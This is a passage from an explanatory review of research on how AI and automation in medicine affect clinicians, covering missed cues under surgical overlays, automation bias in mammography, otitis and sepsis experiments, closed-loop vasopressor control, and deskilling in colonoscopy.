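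That is a direct measurement of a lost cue, and the effect is large, although the exact rates are uncertain. Only four of the 32 said yes when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The higher figures come from more specific questions, ending with whether they had seen a screw, and leading questions can prompt people to agree. Hults and colleagues add that a participant who has spotted one strange object may start looking for others, so only the first object is a clean test.

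Hults and colleagues found three more experiments with image guidance in surgery. These systems put similar drawings on a similar screen, though they weren't AI. The table shows how many people noticed each object.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, first experiment | Screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, first experiment | Displaced optic nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
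| Dixon, second experiment | Screw | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon, second experiment | Displaced optic nerve | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus, probe in a model head | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett, video of an operation | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |
| Hughes-Hallett, video of an operation | Suture in the centre | 22 of 24 | 44 of 49 |

In Dixon's second experiment, the group without an overlay had the same guidance on a second monitor, and the overlay no longer improved navigation. But putting guidance on a second monitor doesn't reliably prevent missed cues. Marcus and colleagues also gave guidance on a separate screen to ten medical students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope. The guidance made them faster and more precise, but only four of them noticed the clip.

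Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no effect of the overlay on whether 73 surgeons and residents noticed the swab, but a large effect of mental workload. Only 3 of the 39 who had to count instrument movements noticed it, against 16 of the 34 who just watched. The researchers suspect that the earlier systems did harm because they were laborious to use, since Dixon's participants had to keep a tracked probe in the camera's line of sight. If so, a tool that reduces the surgeon's work could help the surgeon notice more. However, nobody in this experiment needed the overlay, so it took less of their attention than it would during an operation.

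Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people notice unexpected things. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers, which suggests that experts do better when the unexpected object matters to their job. But when 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, two-thirds failed to report a large breast mass, and their years of experience reportedly did not predict who missed it. That study involved no AI marker, so the search for nodules alone was enough to make them miss the mass.

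### Where endoscopists look

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, ten of them novices. Each person wore eye-tracking glasses and watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe boxes around suspected polyps and once without. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and in the other 12 the software had boxed normal tissue.

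The viewers' eyes travelled a median of 233 cm with the boxes and 249 cm without them. In the videos without polyps, the distance fell from 369 cm to 330 cm. Troya and colleagues suggest that viewers were waiting for a box to appear. Unaided viewers took a median of 3.0 seconds to find a polyp. The software marked polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds, but viewers were no faster with it, perhaps because they had to check each box. They also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often with the software, in a median of six videos instead of four.

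None of this shows that the software made anyone miss a cue. The typical viewer found 16 of the 17 polyps with or without it, so the test was too easy to reveal a loss. Less eye movement may not be a bad sign either. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, analysed 158 colonoscopies by five experts. In examinations where the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, their eyes moved in smaller steps and spent 13.7% of the time on the bottom edge of the screen, against 9.6% in the others. The study can't show that looking there caused the finds, but it suggests that a tool does more harm by drawing the eye away from the edges than by slowing it down.

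The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* reports a randomised trial in Japan in which endoscopists heard a high tone when they looked at the edge of the screen and a low one when they didn't. Across 400 patients, the tones raised the share of examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma from 39.2% to 53.3%, without significantly lengthening the examinations. Only endoscopists who had rarely looked at the edges benefited, and detection of advanced adenomas did not improve. The trial shows that a narrow gaze can cause endoscopists to miss adenomas, but it did not test CADe, which might prevent those misses by marking polyps at the edge with a box.

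Watching a clip is also easier than examining a patient, since the viewer doesn't have to steer the scope. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier studies and adds gaze recordings from 80 segments of live examinations. Endoscopists who are also steering may rely on the boxes more than Troya's viewers did.

### Why an unmarked area looks safe

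A missing AI mark is evidence that a patch on a mammogram is harmless. Suppose a radiologist thinks a faint patch has a 10% chance of being cancer, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless patches, and it has not marked this one. Harmless patches go unmarked nine times as often as cancers do, so the odds fall to 1 to 81, a risk of about 1.2%, and the radiologist is right to be less concerned.

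But the AI may be worse at detecting faint cancers than cancers in general. If it marks only half of the faint ones, a missing mark lowers the risk to about 6%, roughly five times the radiologist's new estimate. This weakness is likely to be common, because people and software tend to struggle with the same cases. In Troya's videos, four of the five polyps that the CADe system took longest to mark were also among the five that unaided viewers took longest to find. And if the AI doesn't look for a problem, a missing mark is no evidence that the problem is absent. The outlines in Dixon's experiment, for example, could never have flagged a screw.

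The psychologist Melina Kunar studied this error in two laboratory experiments, reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). Each experiment had 20 volunteers with no training in reading mammograms, whom she taught what a cancer looks like. In each condition they searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that she had edited in. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of the 100 and the wrong spot in 20. The other 20 had no box.

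Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the box was right and the most when there was no box. The miss rate with misplaced boxes fell in between, partly because volunteers only had to say whether a cancer was present, so mistaking the boxed tissue for a cancer still counted as a hit. In one experiment, Kunar compared showing the boxes at once with showing them after volunteers had searched and answered. Searching first cut the overall miss rate from 29% to 21%, mostly because misplaced boxes led to fewer misses. It did not detectably help on images without a box, and when the box was right, the miss rate rose from 6% to 11%.

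Searching first may not help on unmarked images because people know the software will check their work. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people waiting for the marks to appear looked at less of the image than people without the software. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports that people relied less on the software after learning about its drawbacks, but still benefited from it.

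Kunar's volunteers did worse, but a wrong answer can't show whether a volunteer overlooked the cancer or saw it and dismissed it. A study of professionals comes closer to measuring whether the cue was noticed. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same cases with AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Since the same readers had caught many of these cancers unaided, the cancers were visible to them.

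Some of the fall in detection may have come from readers becoming less willing to call any case suspicious on the second reading, whatever the AI marked. They also cleared more of the 14 harmless cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, 39% against 21% on the first reading. Their gaze on the missed cancers changed very little, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second. That could hardly explain such a large fall in detection, so many readers probably looked at the cancer and then dismissed it.

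On a more balanced set of cases, a narrower search did not reduce accuracy. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the cancers instead of 4.4. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They caught 87% of the cancers instead of 82%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

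The two results are consistent if a narrower search helps when the AI has marked the right spot and hurts when it hasn't. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers and, as in Taib's study, readers' detection of those 10 falls by 32 percentage points. Readers would then miss about three cancers they would have found unaided, so the marks would have to help them find at least four more among the other 90 for a net gain. A good tool can plausibly do that, because unaided readers miss many cancers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Readers missed about 30% of them, far more than when they searched for the same cancers in a set where half the cases were positive.

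### Losing the sense of touch

Surgeons learn a lot from how tissue resists. A tumour feels hard inside a soft organ, and a scarred plane holds where a healthy one would give way. A surgeon can feel a vessel pull and ease off before it tears. In keyhole surgery, surgeons still feel some of this through the long instruments. *Role of haptic feedback technologies and novel engineering developments for surgical training* (2025) reports that this feedback was lost entirely in robotic surgery, where the surgeon works from a console.

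Surgeons operating with a robot judge how hard they are pulling by eye instead of by touch, from how far the tissue stretches, whether it turns pale and how tight a thread looks. Vision works well for judging the strain on tissue they can see, but poorly for finding a lump under the surface. It also depends on a clear view, so an overlay that colours the tissue may cover the signs they rely on.

A surgeon using a robot console that doesn't transmit touch works mainly from the same camera video as the AI software that draws overlays. The surgeon's hunches are therefore less likely to be independent of the software, which reduces how much the surgeon can add to it.

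In March 2024 the manufacturer of the da Vinci robot introduced the da Vinci 5, which has force feedback that lets the surgeon feel push, pull and pressure through the controls. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies that compared robotic surgery with and without a sense of touch. Surgeons who had a sense of touch used less force and performed tasks more accurately, and less experienced surgeons benefited most. Experienced surgeons may have benefited less because they had already learned to judge force by eye.

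Results from real operations are newer and more limited. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (2025) analysed a year of chest operations with the da Vinci 5 at several centres. Experienced surgeons who had the feedback on a medium or high setting used about 20% less force on average and had lower peak force, but surgeons who turn the feedback up may also differ in other ways. Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026), in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, compared settings across 13 rectal cancer operations by a single expert. Only three operations included work with the feedback off, which is too few to tell us much about other surgeons.

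All of these studies measured force or task performance. Gentler handling is good for patients, but none tested whether a surgeon without touch misses a hard lump or an odd tube and notices it once touch returns. An experiment like Dixon's, with a hidden lump instead of a screw, could test this.

If force feedback does restore cues, the advantage over the software may not last. The robot logs the forces. Nishi and colleagues got their data from those logs, and developers could train an AI on them as well.

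### When automatic correction hides a trend

Anaesthetists often keep a patient's blood pressure up with a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. A closed-loop system automates this by reading the pressure, calculating a dose and adjusting the pump, in some versions every second. Suppose the patient is also bleeding slowly somewhere out of sight. As a rough approximation,

*pressure = starting pressure − effect of the blood lost + effect of the drug*

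When a patient is bleeding and the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure stays fixed, the pressure drifts down, and an experienced anaesthetist may become uneasy about the trend long before an alarm sounds. An automatic system that holds the pressure steady has to increase the drug's effect as fast as the effect of the bleeding grows, so the trend appears in the dose instead of the pressure, which everyone watches. An anaesthetist adjusting the drug by hand would still notice, since having to turn it up three times in 20 minutes is itself a reason to ask why.

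The delay is dangerous because the drug doesn't treat the cause. *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers* (2026) explains that treating shock from bleeding requires stopping the bleeding and replacing the lost fluid, with vasopressors only as an addition. If the anaesthetist doesn't notice the rising dose, the first visible sign may be the drop in pressure when the pump reaches its limit, after the patient has lost much more blood. The body adds to the delay by tightening its own vessels early in a bleed, so falling pressure can be a late sign even without a machine.

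In simulations, a controller can keep average blood pressure nearly constant even when the patient is unstable. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* (2019) describes a test by Rinehart and colleagues on 250 simulated cases with a target pressure of 70 mmHg. Average pressure was 70.3 mmHg when the simulated patients were stable and 70.5 mmHg when they were not. Time within the target range fell from 99.5% to 88.6%, but someone looking only at the average would not have noticed the instability. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, tested ten versions of such a controller on a hardware simulator in bleeding scenarios. They tested how the controllers performed, so the study doesn't show whether a person supervising one would realise that the patient was bleeding.

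In a two-hour trial on 40 patients recovering from heart surgery, reported in *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* (2023), patients on the automatic system had low blood pressure 1.4% of the time, against 12.5% with standard care. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (2026) describes the evidence as limited to small, short trials in controlled settings. Felippe, Dias and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (2026) that a faulty sensor can lead to persistent wrong dosing while the curves look smooth, and that supervisors may lose track of what the system is doing. They also note that researchers rarely measure how quickly clinicians take over or how often they override the system.

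A tool could therefore plausibly hide a bleed, but these trials did not test this. The best support comes from aviation. In 1985 a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot countered the turn by moving the controls further and further, and the crew did not realise how close it was to its limit. When the captain switched it off, the plane rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. An anaesthetist has more warning than that crew did, because the patient's heart rate and the blood in the suction bottle can also reveal a bleed if someone is looking at them.

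There is also a strong case for automation. Felippe and colleagues report that under current practice, patients given norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, spend about half of the treatment time outside their target blood pressure range, and that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to a drop. An anaesthetist who didn't have to make constant adjustments could watch the operation instead. Boitor, Surcel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, make a similar argument for warning scores, which track several vital signs at once and can interrupt a clinician's narrow focus, although they present this benefit as theoretical.

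A visible trend also helps only if someone notices it. In a simulation that Hults and colleagues review, a patient's vital signs showed a steadily worsening loss of blood and fluid. Fourteen of the 40 nursing students missed it, even though no machine was correcting the numbers.

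## How a suggestion changes a clinician's judgment

Noticing a cue does little good if clinicians then dismiss it, as many of the mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study probably did when the AI had not marked a cancer. Researchers can test for this effect, called automation bias, fairly directly by planting errors in a tool's advice and counting how many clinicians accept them. Usually a large share do, including senior clinicians. In one recent experiment, however, physicians took poor advice and still made good decisions.

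### How a machine's answer displaces a clinician's own

People who see an answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate percentages of tumour cells, once alone and once with AI support, and measured how far the AI's figure pulled their estimates. The simplest model of that pull is a weighted average:

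*final estimate = own estimate + w × (AI's estimate − own estimate)*

If w, the weight given to the AI's estimate, is 0.3, a pathologist who would have said 40% and sees the AI's 60% ends up at 46%. This shift can be useful, because averaging two estimates that err independently usually gives a better one, and AI support did improve the experts' performance overall. Anchoring does harm when w depends on something other than the quality of the advice. In Aubreville's experiment, the AI's estimates had more influence under time pressure, which does not make the advice better.

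A wrong suggestion can bias a clinician even when it comes from a person. OR Manager (2025) describes an experiment in which orthopaedic surgeons solved clinical cases that came with a wrong referral diagnosis. Confirmation bias affected 26.3% of their initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones, so further thought removed only part of it. *Augmentation or erosion* cites another experiment, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. An AI tool may be no more persuasive than a mistaken colleague, but it can give advice on every case.

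Clinicians who have a suggested answer tend to look for evidence that fits it. A radiologist who has read "probably malignant" will look for an irregular edge, which a lot of harmless tissue also has. Language models make this even easier because they supply a supporting argument along with the answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. The surgeons changed 7.57% of the ratings from approval to disapproval and 2.59% the other way. Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had mostly been too ready to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. The expert answers may have anchored the surgeons too, so the same bias could explain some of the revisions.

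When a clinician still feels uneasy after seeing a suggestion, the easiest explanation is that the unease is a mistake, and often it is. Suppose an overlay is right 95% of the time, and the surgeon feels uneasy in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. Unease is then six times as likely when the overlay is wrong, so it raises the odds of an error from 1:19 to 6:19, or from a 5% chance to 24%. The surgeon is correct to think that the overlay is probably right, but a 24% chance of error is far too high to cut a duct without another look.

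In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgments for wrong advice more often, but it was associated with larger drops in performance among those who relied on the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that numerical outputs, such as a probability shown to two decimal places, can seem more precise than the data justify.

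Clinicians may also worry about blame. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that they could face liability for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has reportedly received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Fear of liability probably favours agreement with the AI, because a clinician who wrongly overruled a recorded warning would find the decision hard to defend. This is a guess, and the experiments below can't measure the effect because nobody in them risked a lawsuit.

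### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Clinicians can make an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion, as when a surgeon cuts along a misplaced line. They can also make an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag, as when a surgeon cuts into a vessel because the overlay had not coloured it as dangerous.

A clinician can compare a wrong suggestion with the tissue and find it odd. When the tool has flagged nothing, there is no claim to disagree with, so a clinician with a hunch that something is wrong has to raise the question alone.

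Clinicians can also respond well to one kind of AI error and badly to another. With AI, Taib's readers did better than before on the harmless cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, but much worse on the cancers it had missed. A hospital that tested only the wrongly flagged cases would have concluded that the tool was safe.

Even so, most experiments plant wrong suggestions, perhaps because these are easier to build and to score.

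### Planting errors

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

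Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The rates were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. They compare results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones, and the right ones presumably raised accuracy. If a very experienced radiologist would have scored 65% with no suggestion, the wrong ones lowered the score by about 20 points, not 37.

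A Swedish experiment on ear infections does include an unaided baseline. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care physicians and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or holding fluid without acute infection. The participants then classified the same pictures in a new order, this time with probabilities from a fictitious AI. These probabilities favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The table splits the results by whether the AI was right.

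| Clinical experience | AI right: alone | AI right: with AI | AI wrong: alone | AI wrong: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% | 81% | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% | 83% | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

Correct AI suggestions raised every group's accuracy, and incorrect ones lowered it. The most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points on the three pictures with incorrect suggestions, more than any other group's, although Hedman and colleagues write that these suggestions did not mislead them. The estimate is rough because it comes from 34 physicians judging three pictures each.

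When the AI disagreed with them, participants were about as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one. They corrected 784 of 1,530 wrong answers (51%) when the AI was right, and abandoned 174 of 322 right answers (54%) when it was wrong. Some of this was ordinary wavering, because participants also dropped 9% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them. The three pictures with wrong suggestions were also harder, so participants had less reason to be sure of their answers.

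Those 174 cases are the closest these experiments come to showing an overruled intuition, since each participant had picked the right answer minutes earlier. Dratsch's design can't show whether a radiologist who followed a wrong rating suppressed a doubt or never had one.

The closest equivalent in surgery is an experiment by Morais and colleagues, published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), 19 surgeons judged mock AI overlays that suggested where to cut on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. They accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays and 60.6% (43 of 71) of the incorrect ones.

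The surgeons could tell good overlays from bad ones, but only slightly. Their overall accuracy of 65.4% implies that about 69% of all overlays were correct, compared with about 74% of those a surgeon approved. That is a small improvement, given that the surgeon's approval is supposed to be the safeguard. The surgeons also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct overlays, so blind trust can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem may be that a still frame is hard to judge.

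That makes the experiment a weaker guide to real operations. Surgeons would probably catch more wrong overlays in a live operation, where they can pull on the tissue and watch how it moves. But they would also be busier and have less time to study each frame, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether wrong advice from a language model would mislead physicians who had training in AI and were free to ignore the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, and that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers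 had inserted into three of the six cases.

The newsletter AI-Rx gives the average diagnostic reasoning score as 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 14 points lower in the group with flawed advice, where the share of correct top diagnoses was also 18.3 points lower. Since some physicians never opened the chatbot, the effect on those who read the errors was presumably larger. Both groups had access to the model, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and doesn't show whether physicians would have done better with no AI. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't keep flawed advice from lowering scores.

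### Does experience protect?

When the advice is wrong, senior clinicians get more answers right than junior ones. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group's ratings were also much more biased, with an average bias score of 4.0 against 1.2 for the very experienced group. In Aubreville's study, pathologists with more experience and more belief in their own ability relied less on the AI. However, feeling confident while using the AI was associated with relying on it more, so feeling sure is not much of a safeguard against wrong advice.

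But clinicians who score higher after misleading suggestions may still have lost as much accuracy as the others. In the otitis study, the most experienced physicians scored 36% on the misleading pictures and the students 17%, yet both groups had lost about 20 points. The physicians did better mainly because they started higher. The same may be true, at least in part, of Dratsch's results. Without an unaided reading, we can't tell how much of the senior radiologists' advantage came from resisting the suggestions and how much from being better at reading mammograms.

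If a tool swayed expert and weaker readers equally, the experts would lose more correct calls because they make more of them to begin with. Suppose a tool misses 20 cancers, of which an expert working alone would find 12 and a weaker reader three. If both drop a third of their correct calls because the software has marked nothing, the expert misses four cancers they would have found alone, and the weaker reader misses one.

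Povyakalo and colleagues reported in 2013 that computer prompts in mammography, which had seemed to make no difference on average, slightly helped weaker readers detect easier cancers but made the best readers worse at detecting difficult ones. The software predated modern AI, and the group of top readers was very small, so the result matters today mainly as a warning that a tool with no average effect may still help some clinicians and harm others.

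A recent trial with surgeons may show the same pattern. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real operations, with or without AI overlays, and recorded an adverse event when they believed an injury had occurred. Surgeons without a Japanese certificate of skill in keyhole surgery recognised injuries more often with the overlays, but certified surgeons recognised them less often, in 70.4% of cases with the overlays and 84.6% without them. This difference among certified surgeons was not statistically significant, and the comparison was exploratory. The paper suggests that overlays may distract experienced surgeons, but describes this explanation as speculative.

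So experience seems to give partial protection, and less than senior clinicians' scores suggest. Consultants may not always know when to ignore a tool, so it would be a mistake to assume that it is safe for them to use, especially since their judgment is the most worth keeping.

### Turning bad advice into good decisions

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors. The AI system compared each patient with the 100 most similar records in its data and recommended the treatment associated with the fewest deaths.

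The recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' actual decisions when tested on the records of 6,928 patients. But the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, which is where a doctor would most want help.

Sivaraman and colleagues then asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat up to six complex cases, choosing from 14 to 16 plans for each. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and plans with the top rating counted as optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice and withheld it in one case for comparison. They also estimated how often physicians would have chosen well had they always followed the advice.

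| Form of advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better choices than they would have by always following the recommendations. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw which options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for independent thought.

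The physicians showed automation bias. Those with a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, while unaided physicians chose it 8.0% of the time, and the shift was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good. Many moved only part of the way toward the recommendation, which protected them when it was poor. The plans formed a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. When the advice was poor, physicians picked a plan next to the recommended one 38.8% of the time, against 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they did so less often than unaided physicians, 21.3% against 48.7%. The increase under poor advice was not statistically significant alone, but the difference between the effects of poor and good advice was. Under poor advice, the neighbouring plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

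Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation helped, even though it was often mistaken, because physicians reconsidered the case when they saw a treatment they disagreed with. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look again, and five of those had received a single recommendation. One said it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. On this account, a clear suggestion can provoke a hunch by giving the doctor something specific to object to. Lists of options seem instead to have used up attention, and several physicians were frustrated to see opposing recommendations with similar confidence. Warnings about what to avoid could do direct harm. When they wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

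This result is encouraging, but comparing it with the AI's 31.8% makes it look stronger than it is, because the AI was usually wrong. The better comparison is with physicians working alone, who scored 47.1%, and the gain over them was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The experiment therefore shows that physicians can use weak advice without doing worse, but not that the advice improved their decisions. The result also fits the wider finding that people using AI do well when they are better at the task than the AI is.

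The results may differ from those of the planted-error experiments partly because the participants had different choices. A doctor can move a sepsis plan one step towards the AI's suggestion and keep some of their own judgment, but a participant choosing among three diagnoses for an eardrum can only keep their answer or give it up. The figures for the surgical experiment count only whether surgeons accepted or rejected each overlay, so they can't show whether a surgeon would have cut a few millimetres away from a bad line, which is always an option in a real operation.

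The sepsis physicians also had a median of 106 seconds per case to reason about several minutes' worth of information. They were mostly experienced academics who had volunteered for a study about AI. None was treating a real patient, and the study used the specialists' ratings instead of survival as its measure.

### What planted errors can show

Planting errors is a good way to find out whether clinicians are susceptible to bad advice, and they are. It is a poor way to find out how much harm a tool will do, since that depends on how often the tool is wrong:

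*average gain = share of right suggestions × gain when right − share of wrong suggestions × loss when wrong*

In the otitis study, accuracy rose by 16 points when the AI was right and fell by 16 when it was wrong. Participants couldn't tell good corrections from bad ones, but they still gained about 11 points on average because the AI was wrong on only three of 21 pictures. At Dratsch's error rate of 12 in 40, they would have gained about 6 points. The gain would have disappeared only if the AI had been wrong half the time.

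A good tool can also help only if clinicians are willing to defer to it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 physicians in Turkish emergency departments judged chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. They initially missed subtle collapses 339 times, and in 211 of those instances (62%) they chose to order a CT scan after seeing the AI's mark. The study used only correct AI output, so it can't show how the same physicians would have responded to a false alarm. Ordering a scan is also better than simply accepting the AI's answer, because the scan can prove the AI wrong.

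The loss per error is unlikely to stay the same as errors become rarer, which complicates this reassuring arithmetic. Participants who see a wrong suggestion every third case may become suspicious, whereas a surgeon whose overlay has been right for six months may hardly check it. Planted-error experiments could therefore understate how often clinicians accept a wrong suggestion, while overstating how often they encounter one. The experiments could also overstate acceptance, since they carry no consequences and people may be more careful with real patients.

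An average also counts all errors equally. In gallbladder surgery, a slightly neater dissection in many patients does not make up for one severed bile duct. If the overlay's errors occur mostly in patients with unusual anatomy, they will affect the patients for whom a surgeon's unease is most useful.

Reported rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers use different denominators. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases, and Aubreville reports a rate of 7%. In Hedman's otitis study, participants gave up their correct answer 54% of the time when the computer wrongly contradicted it, but these 174 answers were only 3% of all their answers.

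There is less evidence about mistakes that machines made on their own than about mistakes planted by researchers. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, while surgeons accepted wrong overlays 60% of the time. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners they did not need.

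## Whether regular use of AI wears skills away

Clinicians need their own judgment to resist a wrong suggestion, and that judgment depends on practice that an AI tool may take over. A surgeon who has lost the sense of what normal anatomy looks like will feel no unease when something is wrong. Researchers have looked for such losses mostly in colonoscopy, because hospitals already record how often each doctor finds a precancerous growth. A Polish study found that doctors' unaided performance dropped sharply within months of the introduction of AI software. Studies in Norway and Japan found no drop, but they conflict with the Polish result less than they seem to.

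### How a skill could fade or grow

An endoscopist working alone has to search every fold of the bowel and judge each odd patch. With CADe, the software often marks where to look with a box, so the doctor gets more practice at judging boxes and less at finding polyps. The doctor also learns less from laboratory results. When a doctor spots a faint patch unaided and the laboratory reports an adenoma, the doctor learns that the faint look was worth trusting. If the software spotted it, the same report mostly confirms that the software was right. A doctor who expects a box may also search less carefully. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill.

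The same tool could also be a good way for doctors to learn. They normally get almost no feedback on the polyps they miss during a colonoscopy. When the tool draws a box around a flat growth that a doctor was about to pass over, the doctor sees the mistake immediately. Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs this kind of quick, clear feedback.

Clinicians may do worse without the tool because they have lost an ability (deskilling), because they never acquired it as trainees (never-skilling), or because they still have it but pay less attention after getting used to the tool's support. This lapse in attention should pass soon after the tool is removed, while a faded skill needs practice to come back. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the simplest of these harms to repair, at least in principle, whereas a trainee who never had the skill needs teaching from scratch.

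### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the introduction, they used the software on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without CADe before and after it was introduced.

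The study measured the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). ADR fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

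That would be a large and rapid loss. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of much else that changed over the same winter.

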